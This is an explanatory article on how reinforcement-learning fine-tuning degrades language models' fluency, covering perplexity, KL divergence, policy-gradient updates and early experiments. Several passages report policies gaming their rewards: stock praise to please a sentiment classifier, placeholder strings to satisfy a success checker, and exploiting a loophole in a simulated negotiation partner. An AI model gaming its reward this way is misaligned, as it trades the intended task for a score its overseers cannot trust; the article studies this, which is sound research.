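# Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models and its effect on fluency

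## Language models, task rewards and how fluency is measured

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and can write by drawing from them. Developers usually train one in stages, first teaching it to predict text that people have written, which makes it a fluent writer. They may then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes, a scoring procedure grades the finished text, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make texts like the high-scoring ones more probable. Chat assistants are trained this way, and Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, credit such training with most of the recent gains of models that reason through mathematics and programming problems.

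The scores used in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning usually measure success at a task and depend little on the quality of the prose, so a score can rise while the writing becomes repetitive, ungrammatical, formulaic or unreadable. Sullivan and Koller report that leading models increasingly produce nonstandard and occasionally illegible wording. The damage is hard to state in one number because the common measures of fluency capture different things, and text that repeats itself endlessly gets the best scores on the most popular one.

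### From tokens to fluent text

Language models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

To generate text, a program picks a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next distribution. It can pick each token at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding), or extend several partial texts in parallel to look for the most probable complete text (beam search).

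Pretraining adjusts a language model's parameters to raise the probability of each next token in a very large body of human text. Probabilities must add up to one, so any probability the model gives to ungrammatical continuations reduces the probability left for those people use, and its error grows. The model therefore learns spelling, word order and idiom without being given explicit rules. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, call this structural learning, in which the model learns, for example, that adjectives come before nouns, but learns nothing about using language to get something done.

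Language models produce fluent text before reinforcement learning, but their output is already somewhat more repetitive than human writing. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) compared a model's next-token predictions with the words people had written in the same places. The predicted token had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, against 49% for the human text. Any repetition found after reinforcement learning therefore needs to be compared with the level before it.

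### Policy, reference model, task reward, proxy

In one task from *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022), the model receives the opening of a film review, up to 64 tokens long, and has to continue it for 48 tokens so that the review comes out positive, even if the opening was hostile. A classifier, a separate model trained on reviews labelled positive or negative, then gives the text a higher score the more favourable it looks.

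The model being trained is called the policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule for choosing actions. Here an action is the choice of one token, from about 50,000 in the case of GPT-2, the OpenAI model used for this task, and the rule is the set of next-token probabilities. The task reward is the classifier's score, given once for the complete text rather than for each word. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy, usually from before reinforcement learning began. Weights & Biases' *An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning* describes a film-review experiment of the same design, with the untrained copy as the reference model. Changes in the policy can be measured against the reference model, and many training runs also subtract from the reward a KL penalty that grows with the policy's distance from it.

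The experimenters wanted natural, favourable reviews and used a classifier's output as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they wanted. A proxy can rise while the quality it stands in for falls. When Ramamurthy and colleagues removed the KL penalty from a standard training method, the average classifier score rose from 0.49 to 0.85 because the policy wrote stock praise such as "worth watching" whatever the opening had been about.

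### Why train on a score at all

Imitation already yields fluent text, but Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave two reasons to add reinforcement learning. The first is a mismatch between training and use, which they named exposure bias. In pretraining, the model always predicts the next word of a text that a person wrote, but in use it predicts the next word of a text it has written itself. One error puts it in a context unlike its training data, where further errors are more likely, so errors accumulate. Reinforcement learning addresses this mismatch by training the model on its own output, including its errors.

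Their other reason was that imitation optimises the wrong quantity. Researchers judged translations and summaries by BLEU and ROUGE, two scores that count n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) shared with a human-written version. BLEU, used for translation, mainly measures precision. It takes the fraction of the output's n-grams that occur in the human translation, usually for runs of one to four words, combines these fractions in a geometric mean and penalises short output. ROUGE, used for summarisation, emphasises recall. ROUGE-2 is the fraction of two-word runs in the human summary that also appear in the machine's.

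Ordinary training cannot optimize such a score directly, because the score is not differentiable. Training computes how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the error, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. But a tiny change in a parameter only shifts the word probabilities slightly. It normally leaves the chosen words, and hence the count, unchanged, until at some threshold a word changes and the count jumps. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by using only the score's value. It samples a text, scores it, and makes the sampled words more or less probable depending on the score.

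ROUGE can score a garbled summary higher than a fluent one. If the human summary is "the minister resigned after the vote", the garbled output "after the minister resigned the vote" contains four of its five two-word sequences and gets a ROUGE-2 of 0.8, while the fluent paraphrase "she quit once parliament had voted" contains none and gets zero. In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) compared several metrics with human judgments of machine-written news summaries. They found rank correlations of 0.12 to 0.14 between ROUGE and readability, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

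Ranzato and colleagues' method raised scores by one to three points over imitation in summarisation, translation and image captioning. It could not start from a random policy, which almost never produces anything worth reinforcing when the vocabulary has 10,000 words or more and sentences are 10 to 30 words long. They therefore started with a model trained by imitation and let reinforcement learning change it gradually. Reinforcement learning on text generally takes the form of fine-tuning for the same reason, so the model starts out fluent and can lose that fluency.

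Their experiments also include an early case in which optimising one proxy metric lowered a similar one. On headline writing, the model trained by imitation had a BLEU score of 8.16. Training on BLEU raised that to 9.32, but training on ROUGE lowered it to 5.80, even though both metrics count word sequences shared with the same human headlines.

### Fluency, readability, meaning and variety

Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, define a fluent text as one that is natural, grammatical and easy to read, as if a native speaker had written it, whether or not it is true. Ease of reading should have its own name, readability, because current models can write grammatical text that is hard to read. Sullivan and Koller quote a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", and give the plain version,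 "Only owners can merge." The first sentence is grammatical, but a reader outside the project will have to work out what it means.

Meaning can drift while the sentences stay well formed. Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish structural drift, a loss of fluency, from semantic drift, in which words stop meaning what people mean by them. In their experiments, a speaker model describes one of two pictures, a listener model has to pick the right one, and both are rewarded for success. If the two models train together, they can earn the reward with any code they share, so the word "bear" need not refer to a bear. Sullivan and Koller show a recent case in which a small model trained by reinforcement learning on school arithmetic wrote about the cost of a dog when the quantity in the problem was the cost of grooming it.

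Rewarding fluent language does not ensure that messages keep their meaning. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) used a translation game in which the reward included the probability that a language model assigned to each message. This reduced drift somewhat, but the messages still lost their original meaning, and the policy relied heavily on very common grammatical words.

Variety is a property of a collection of texts. If a policy answers every prompt with the same flawless sentence, examining that sentence alone will not reveal the problem.

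### Perplexity

The usual automatic measure of fluency is perplexity. It starts from the surprise of each token, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a language model gave it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | earlier tokens) )

Take the four-token text "The film was great", with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Surprise |
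|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| film | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| was | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| great | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The surprises add up to 5.99 and average 1.50, and exp(1.50) is about 4.5. Ranzato and colleagues describe this figure, the perplexity, as roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step. One of their trained models had a perplexity of 50, while an untrained one would have a perplexity close to its vocabulary size, about 10,000. If the last word of the example were "greatly", with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would rise from 4.5 to 17.8, so a single ungrammatical token in a short text is easy to detect.

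Perplexities are comparable only if they were computed with the same model, tokenization and procedure. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports that one version of GPT-2 had a perplexity of 19.44 on a test text cut into separate blocks. On the same text, the perplexity was 16.44 when the blocks overlapped, which gave tokens more preceding context.

A more serious confusion is that researchers use one name for two different quantities. The first is a fixed model's score on text that the tuned policy writes, which measures how ordinary that text is according to the fixed model. The second is the tuned policy's score on text that people wrote, which measures how well the policy still predicts human writing. The two can give opposite results. A policy that wrote only five perfect sentences would score very well on the first and very badly on the second, because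 it would give almost no probability to anything else a person might write.

Repetition improves the first figure, a defect that matters greatly for reinforcement learning. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large generate 5,000 continuations of web page openings for each way of picking tokens, then scored them with the same model. They also counted how many continuations ended in a loop, with a phrase occurring at least three times in a row.

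| Source of the text | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Sampling from the likeliest tokens (95% of the probability) | 13.13 | 0.36% |

The texts that repeated themselves had by far the lowest perplexity because, as Holtzman and colleagues found, each time a phrase recurs, the model gives it a higher probability of recurring again. Suppose a 48-token review begins with the four tokens of the example above and then falls into a loop whose tokens each have a probability of 0.95. Its perplexity is about 1.2, far lower than that of any human review. People do not write the most probable text, and Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is because speakers avoid stating the obvious.

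The right target is therefore the perplexity of human text, and a lower figure is a warning. In support of this, *Mirostat* (2020) reports a nearly linear relation between the logarithm of perplexity and the amount of repetition in its experiments, and cites earlier reports that people prefer text whose perplexity is neither too high nor too low. Even within the normal range, perplexity is only a rough guide. In the comparison by Scialom and colleagues, the score from a language model had a correlation of 0.21 with readability and 0.08 with relevance. The correlation with readability was weak, though better than that of ROUGE.

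In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) trained a dialogue system for tasks such as booking trains and measured how well it predicted human test dialogues. Reinforcement learning on individual words raised its perplexity from 3.98 to 17.11. The increase measures how far the system had moved from human wording, but not what it wrote instead. Its output consisted of strings of placeholders for train numbers, days and places, because the program that checked for success looked only for those items.

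Published tables do not always make clear which figure they contain. Ramamurthy and colleagues label theirs "Perplexity (GPT-2)", which could mean either, since the policy in the film-review task is itself a GPT-2. The starting value of 32 suggests the second. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled text from a larger GPT-2 using only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, close to the setting used for the reviews, the text had a perplexity of only 6.88 under that same model.

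### Distance between distributions

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a policy π and a reference model π_ref it is the average, over texts that the policy writes, of the difference in log probability:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of [ ln π(text) − ln π_ref(text) ]

KL divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and its true value is never negative. Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the KL divergence of the model from the distribution of human language. They note that nobody can compute the human distribution, and they treat it as an unknown fixed point to prove theorems. In practice, researchers use the reference model instead.

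KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose that after "The film was" the reference model gives "great" a probability of 0.25, and the tuned policy gives it 1. The divergence from policy to reference is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The divergence from reference to policy is infinite, because the policy gives zero probability to words that the reference model still uses. The KL penalty uses the first order, so it mainly discourages the policy from writing text that is improbable under the reference model. Sullivan and Koller's definition uses the second order, with human language as the reference, so the divergence grows when the policy stops writing what people write.

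The second order also links drift to perplexity. The logarithm of a policy's perplexity on human text equals the text's inherent unpredictability plus the policy's divergence from the text, both measured per token. The text's unpredictability is unknown, but training does not change it, so it cancels out in a comparison of the policy before and after training. The rise in perplexity from 3.98 to 17.11 in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues therefore means that the policy moved about 1.5 nats per token further from the human dialogues.

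KL divergence is a misleading measure of fluency because it shows how far a policy has moved from the reference model but not in what direction. A policy that has learned to answer politely may be as far from the reference model as one that has learned to babble. Programs usually estimate the divergence by averaging the difference in log probability over the few texts they have sampled. Samuel and colleagues describe this estimate as very rough and sometimes negative, which a true divergence cannot be. They instead used the complete next-token distribution at every step, which gives a steadier estimate with almost no extra computation.

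### Counting repetition and asking for ratings

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-grams. The text "great film great film great film" contains five two-word sequences, only two of them different, so its distinct-2 is 0.4. In the film-review task without a KL penalty, Ramamurthy and colleagues found that distinct-2 fell from 0.294 to 0.200 as the stock praise spread, while perplexity rose from 32.2 to 40.7. Distinct-n is low for repetitive text, even when the text's perplexity under a fixed model is good. But incoherent text can score well on distinct-n, since words drawn at random from a dictionary would score close to 1. Distinct-n also tends to fall as the sample grows, because common phrases recur, so two values are comparable only for samples of similar size.

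Human ratings come closest to measuring what fluency means, but they are slow and noisy. Samuel and colleagues hired five native speakers of Norwegian to compare 300 pairs of responses, which took each of them 15 to 20 hours. Excluding ties, an individual annotator agreed with the consensus 83.2% of the time, so no automatic measure can be expected to agree with a single annotator much more often than that.

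Raters also have trouble judging qualities separately. In the summaries studied by Scialom and colleagues, readability and relevance ratings had a correlation of 0.77, partly because an unreadable summary conveys very little. A rater who sees one text at a time also cannot notice that the policy writes the same thing for everyone. But raters can still catch problems that automatic metrics miss. Ramamurthy and colleagues asked three raters per text to judge quality and fluency separately. On two of the four tasks they tested this way, people preferred the model trained only by imitation to one with a common form of reinforcement learning added, although the second model had scored higher on the automatic metrics.

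Having another model rate fluency is cheaper than using human annotators. Samuel and colleagues trained a fluency scorer on two kinds of sentence pair: learners' sentences with their corrections, and clean Norwegian sentences with versions translated into English and back. On pairs where the annotators agreed on a preference, the scorer matched them 85.5% of the time. Such a scorer is reliable for faults like those in its training data. Early in one training run, it gave the policy a relatively low score of 87.5%. Inspection showed that this was because the policy sometimes answered in English, not because its Norwegian was poor. Even a good scorer is only a proxy for fluency, and it remains informative only as long as the policy is not trained to raise its score.

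### Plotting reward against perplexity

A single pair of numbers, reward and perplexity at the end of training, depends on when the experimenter happened to stop. Zhao and colleagues proposed to draw the whole trade-off in what they call the Language Constrained Reward curve. At each checkpoint i, a saved copy of the policy, they record its perplexity on human test dialogues, pᵢ, and its average task reward, Rᵢ. For every perplexity budget x, the curve then gives the best reward reached within it:

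y(x) = the largest Rᵢ among checkpoints with pᵢ < x

Suppose four checkpoints have perplexities of 5, 6, 9 and 12 and rewards of 3, 5, 7 and 6.5, respectively. With a perplexity limit of 7, only the first two qualify, and the best reward is 5. Raising the limit to 10 increases the best reward to 7. Raising it to 15 makes no difference, because the fourth checkpoint has a lower reward than the third. The curve of best reward against perplexity limit therefore never falls. With a good training method, it climbs steeply at low perplexity limits, where the policy still predicts human language well.

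The curve of reward against perplexity can change which method looks better. In a negotiation game over books, hats and balls, training on individual words raised the reward from 3.75 to 7.61 and the perplexity from 5.23 to 8.23. An alternative method applied reinforcement learning to a compact code for the content of each reply and left the part that writes the words unchanged. It finished with a reward of 7.27 and a perplexity of 6.14. Word-level training had the higher final reward, but only the alternative's final result meets a perplexity limit of 7. In the booking task, both methods reached 79% success, with a perplexity of 17.11 for word-level training and 5.22 for the alternative.

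Both axes can mislead. The policy earned its reward of 7.61 by exploiting a loophole in the simulated partner, which eventually gave in if the policy kept insisting on the hat and the ball. Across 200 test scenarios, the policy used five different replies, compared with 109 before reinforcement learning. The horizontal axis has the same limits as the second kind of perplexity. The first kind would be worse, because a policy stuck in a loop would move to the left and appear to have become more fluent. Taking the maximum over many noisy checkpoints also favors the method with the most saved checkpoints.

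Sullivan and Koller study an idealised version of the same picture, with divergence from human language on the horizontal axis and the best attainable reward, measured as the rate of correct answers, on the vertical. They prove that, under their assumptions, allowing more divergence always permits a higher reward. The proof does not establish how steep the curve is for any particular task, so it does not show whether the last worthwhile gain in reward would make the prose slightly stiff or destroy its fluency.

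## How a policy-gradient update changes the text

The policy generates a batch of texts, and each text receives a task reward. The training algorithm subtracts a baseline, usually an average reward, from each text's reward. An optimiser then pushes up the log-probability of every token in the texts that scored above the baseline and pushes it down for every token in the texts that scored below. The update affects fluency only indirectly, through which texts score well.

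### From the average reward to single tokens

Training tries to raise the policy's average reward, J = Σ p(text) × R(text), where the sum runs over every text the policy could write. For this it needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises J fastest. Only the probabilities depend on the parameters, so

∇J = Σ R(text) × ∇p(text)

There are far too many texts to compute this sum. Sampling cannot estimate it in this form either, because the terms lack the factor p(text) that would make the sum an average over the policy's own output. An identity from calculus, ∇p = p × ∇ln p, supplies the factor:

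∇J = average over sampled texts of [ R(text) × ∇ ln p(text) ]

The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The gradient therefore splits into one term per token, each multiplied by the same reward. Williams published this sampling method in 1992 as REINFORCE. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the later algorithms for language models from the same objective.

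If all rewards are positive, as with a classifier that outputs a number between 0 and 1, plain REINFORCE pushes up the probability of every text it samples, though less for bad texts. Subtracting a baseline from the reward gives the advantage, which is negative for texts that score below the baseline. This reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction, because the average of ∇ ln p over the policy's own samples is zero. That average equals Σ ∇p, the gradient of the total probability, which is always one. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) caution in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* that this argument generally fails when the texts come from an older policy or a fixed dataset. For each response, they use the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt as the baseline.

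The effect on a single word is easiest to see in the logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to all vocabulary entries. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) derives what happens when the policy has sampled one token with advantage A and the learning rate is η:

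- the logit of the sampled token changes by η × A × (1 − its probability)
- the logit of every other token changes by −η × A × (that token's probability)

Suppose the policy continues "The film was" with "great", which had a probability of 0.25, and the finished text has an advantage of 0.4. The logit of "great" rises by 0.30η. If the policy had instead written "greatly", with a probability of 0.001, and the text had earned the same score, the logit of "greatly" would have risen by almost 0.40η. The update therefore raises the logit of a slip in a high-scoring text more than it would raise that of the right word, although slips are rare. The logit of a token with a probability of 0.99 rises by only 0.004η, so a single update barely changes the most predictable parts of grammar.

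### What PPO and GRPO change

Plain REINFORCE uses each batch of texts once. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes several update steps on the same batch, so it has to limit how far the policy moves from the version that generated the texts. It does this by clipping the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability at sampling time. If the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2, for example, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to updates from that batch once its ratio rises above 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8.

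A token sampled at a probability of 0.25 in a good text therefore stops being pushed up at 0.30. But the next batch starts from the new value. At 20% per batch, a token could climb from 0.05 to more than 0.50 in 13 batches, so clipping limits how fast a probability changes but does not affect where it ends up. Solway (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning* that clipping has no effect if there is only one update per batch.

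PPO usually also trains a critic, a second network that predicts from an unfinished text how much reward will follow. The advantage of a token then depends on how much the predicted reward rose after that token was added. These predictions can separate useful tokens from useless ones, but only as far as the task reward does, since the critic learns to predict that reward. According to Shen and colleagues, a critic needs to be about as large as the policy and becomes unstable when rewards are sparse, for example when the only signal is whether a final answer is right.

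Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without the critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and computes

advantage of a response = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards removes their scale. If seven of eight reviews score 0.80 and one, which repeats "great" throughout, scores 1.00, the repetitive review gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. The advantages would be the same if the repetitive review had scored 0.81. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that, without such a division, the expected update is close to zero for any prompt on which the policy's rewards hardly vary, and that this also holds for PPO. GRPO offsets much of that damping, so a tiny difference in score can change the wording as much as a large one.

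Neither PPO nor GRPO adds a term for fluency. Both commonly include an optional KL penalty, but it measures distance from the reference model, not fluency. PPO subtracts the penalty from each token's reward, while GRPO subtracts it from the overall objective.

### One score for every token

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that, when the reward depends only on the finished output, GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. If a response succeeds because of one good step, the update reinforces all its tokens, including filler. *DRACO* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks, calls this the method's defining limitation and replaces the single advantage with a separate one for each step.

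If the review "A great film, what I loved from start to end" has an advantage of 0.4, the ungrammatical "what" gets the same multiplier as "great" and "loved". A well-written but neutral plot summary scores below the baseline, so the update lowers the probability of every word in it, including the well-chosen ones. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a token's credit as its own contribution plus the contributions of all the other tokens, which act as noise. In a long text, this noise can be far larger than the token's own contribution.

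Noise of this kind tends to average out. If "what" turns up equally often in high-scoring and low-scoring reviews, the upward and downward changes to its probability cancel over many samples, and the error stays about as common as before. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the net effect of the updates on any feature of the text is proportional to the covariance between that feature and the advantage. Clumsy wording therefore spreads if it correlates with higher scores, whatever the reason. Stock praise correlates with higher scores because the classifier responds to it.

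Cheng and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics problems by measuring the probability of every token before and after single GRPO updates. Nearly half of the tokens became less likely when their text's advantage was positive, or more likely when it was negative. This happens because all tokens share the same parameters, so an update for one token also changes others. The influence is strong mainly between two occurrences of the same token when the model was unsure of it both times. The researchers left such related tokens out of an update and found that the omitted tokens had been raising the probability of the token under study in about 75% of cases, compared with 50% for tokens chosen at random.

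Cancellation requires both failed and successful responses. When Cheng and colleagues trained only on correct solutions, most of the gain in probability went to formatting and template tokens, which occur in nearly every solution. When they included wrong solutions, more of the gain went to words that carry the reasoning. Batches in which almost every answer was right, or almost every answer wrong, weakened this effect, and sometimes the tokens that gained probability were less useful than those that lost it. Keeping all responses to a prompt in the same update, and balancing successes against failures, raised one 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.8% to 45.0%. Without these measures, the model's training had collapsed. The experiments scored answers and did not measure fluency, but they suggest how a phrase common to all successful texts can spread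 when no failed texts containing it offset the gain.

### Three continuations

A small example shows in what order the changes come. Suppose that the policy in the film-review task can continue a prompt in only three ways, and treat each complete continuation as a single action with its own logit. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact gradient for this case, which also follows from averaging the single-token rule above over everything the policy might sample:

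gradient on a logit = probability × (reward − mean reward)

The mean reward is 0.70 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.39.

| Continuation | Probability | Reward | Reward minus mean | Gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, neutral | 0.70 | 0.2 | −0.19 | −0.133 |
| Fluent, positive | 0.25 | 0.8 | +0.41 | +0.103 |
| "great" repeated | 0.05 | 1.0 | +0.61 | +0.031 |

The repetition has the highest reward, but the average update reinforces the fluent positive review more than three times as strongly because the policy generates it five times as often. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes this as a general property of REINFORCE, which on average updates likely tokens more strongly than unlikely ones.

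With a learning rate of 0.4, the first 50 steps raise the mean reward from 0.39 to 0.77. The fluent positive review then has a probability of 0.87, and the probability of the repetition has barely changed, at 0.06. Around step 150, the mean reward passes 0.8. From then on, the fluent positive review scores below average, so its logit falls, and only the repetition's logit still rises. The repetition makes up half of the output by about step 300 and more than nine tenths by step 500.

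The first 50 steps thus add 0.38 to the reward without harming the prose, while the next 450 add about 0.2 and destroy it. Early in training, the model can increase its reward by choosing among fluent texts. Once those options run out, it can increase the reward further only by producing less fluent texts that score higher.

Mei and colleagues prove that gradient ascent of this kind, when it uses exact gradients, approaches the best-rewarded action, with a shortfall in reward that shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to updates from random samples, at any constant learning rate, provided that no two actions have the same average reward. Both proofs assume a fixed list of actions and unlimited time. A real run stops after a limited number of steps, and how far it gets depends heavily on where it started.

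Mei and colleagues show how starting probabilities affect training, using an example with three actions that have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the actions started at probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When the first two probabilities were swapped, the policy moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. If the highest-reward action is broken text and the second-best is good prose, a run like the second one looks stable for thousands of steps before the model starts producing broken text.

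### Why a pretrained model starts out protected

Broken text has a 5% probability in the example, which is high for a pretrained model. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled from all tokens, 0.22% of the texts looped. At that rate, the initial push on the repetition in the example would be about 0.001 instead of 0.031.

A policy-gradient update does not directly reinforce text that the policy never samples, even if that text would earn a high reward. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) shows this on a problem that the starting model never solved. The model received no reward and learned nothing under any of four training methods, although all four succeeded on an easier version that it already solved about 20% of the time. For the same reason, rewarding gibberish does not reduce the fluency of a policy that never writes any.

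*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) finds that training with verifiable rewards mostly stays within what the starting model could already do. One 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 2,436 test questions after training, and before training it had failed only 48 of them over many attempts. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, training raised success at the first attempt from 12% to 96%, but both the starting and trained models solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts at each. Training made rare successes common, and it can do the same for rare kinds of bad prose if the reward favours them.

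In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) measured how strongly the starting distribution affects what a model learns. They took next-token distributions from a trained translation model with about 30,000 vocabulary entries and gave one token a reward of 2, the ten most likely tokens 1 and the rest 0. The token with a reward of 2 became the most probable within 100,000 updates only if it started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability barely rose even after a million updates. They considered this a weakness because it keeps a model from learning better words, but it also slows the learning of worse ones.

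In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied that the analysis had left out standard parts of reinforcement learning. They added a baseline or sampled at a higher temperature, which flattens the distribution so unlikely tokens come up more often. Either change helped move correct words out of the lowest ranks. When they adapted a model to a new kind of text, plain policy gradient raised BLEU from 20.35 to 22.62, and adding a baseline raised it to 24.53. The starting distribution is therefore a weaker constraint than the simulation suggested, and settings that help a policy find good words can also help it find bad ones that score well.

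### What wears the protection down

The number of samples affects how likely rare text is to appear during training. Suppose the policy writes a certain kind of broken text once in 10,000 attempts. With the 1,024 responses per batch that Cheng and colleagues sampled, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10% in one batch but over 99% in 50 batches. Each time it appears and receives a high reward, the update makes it more likely to appear again.

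An update can also make a text more probable before the policy has ever sampled it. Pushing down a sampled token raises the logits of all the others, and an update made for one context changes the predictions in others. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) followed 3,795 problems on which a model's first eight attempts had all failed. During training, the model solved about 65% of them at least once. It probably had a small chance of solving some of them from the start, but correct answers missing from the first samples can evidently still appear in later ones.

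The takeover can be much faster than in the simulations of Choshen and colleagues. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, describe reinforcement learning as next-token training on the model's own output, with each text weighted by its reward. They trained a model to tell whether a row of plus and minus signs contained an even or odd number of minus signs. A quarter of its training examples showed the intermediate steps, and the rest gave only the answer. The model was right every time it wrote out the steps, but only half the time when it guessed the answer without them. Reinforcement learning soon made it always write out the steps.

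They prove, in a simplified setting, that the number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the initial rarity of the better-rewarded kind of text. If each round in the three-continuation example retrained the policy fully on its reward-weighted output, the repetition would become the most common text in the eighth round. Initial rarity therefore delays the better-rewarded text less when each round changes the policy a great deal.

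A high learning rate has a similar effect, and it also makes the policy absorb more of the accidental patterns found in any finite batch. Kiegeland and Kreutzer isolated this second effect by giving every translation a reward of 1, so that the rewards carried no information. Translation quality deteriorated at a learning rate of 0.0001, and much less at 0.00001. Choshen and colleagues saw no improvement in their simulation at any rate below 0.1, so a rate low enough to avoid this damage may also be too low to teach the policy much.

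This matters only if broken text can earn a high reward. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) constructs a case in which a poor starting model sometimes reaches the right answer by a flawed route, and training can then reinforce that route instead of the correct one. If the repetition in the three-continuation example earned 0 instead of 1, its gradient would be −0.017 from the first step, and the same algorithm would end with the fluent positive review.

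Solway's experiment comes close to that second case. Solway trained a reward model to prefer human-written summaries to random tokens, shuffled words, repetitive endings, copies of the input and summaries of other texts, then used PPO to raise this reward without a KL penalty. The resulting summaries were consistently clean and concise, while a model trained only by imitation repeated itself and sometimes produced stray tokens. Half of the batches used human-written summaries in place of the policy's own, and the training changed only a small set of added parameters. Both choices also helped to limit how much the policy changed.

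## What happens to the text when only the reward counts

Solway's reward model had learned to give broken text a low score. Three experiments from 2017 to 2019 used rewards that did not penalise broken text, and the language deteriorated in all three. One policy summarised news, another passed messages between two translation models, and the third bargained over books, hats and balls.

These experiments predate large pretrained models. The policies were recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one token at a time, with layers of only 128 to 400 units. The summariser started from pretrained vectors for single words, the translation models had been trained on TED talks, and the bargaining model on 5,808 short dialogues. None started with the command of English that protects a current model. The results are therefore better evidence of which faults a reward permits than of how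 badly a current model would write.

### News summaries

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model on 287,113 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They first trained it to imitate human summaries, then used reinforcement learning. The reward was ROUGE-L, a metric related to ROUGE-2 that uses the longest sequence of words appearing in the same order in the model's summary and the human one, with gaps allowed. For each article, the model generated one summary by sampling and one by greedy decoding, and the greedy summary's score was the baseline.

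For 100 test articles, five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Reward and imitation together | 39.87 | 15.82 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone produced the highest ROUGE-1, which counts single words shared with the human summary, and by far the least readable summaries. ROUGE-1 rose by 2.86 points, but ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of adjacent words, rose by only 0.94. This suggests that many of the newly matched words were not next to the same words as in the human summary.

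One article was about the racing driver Jenson Button, who had missed a race in Bahrain. The reward-only model's summary opens with two good sentences, taken almost word for word from the article. It continues "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain." and ends with "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." This summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1. The model trained only by imitation wrote mostly whole sentences for the same article and scored 41.58.

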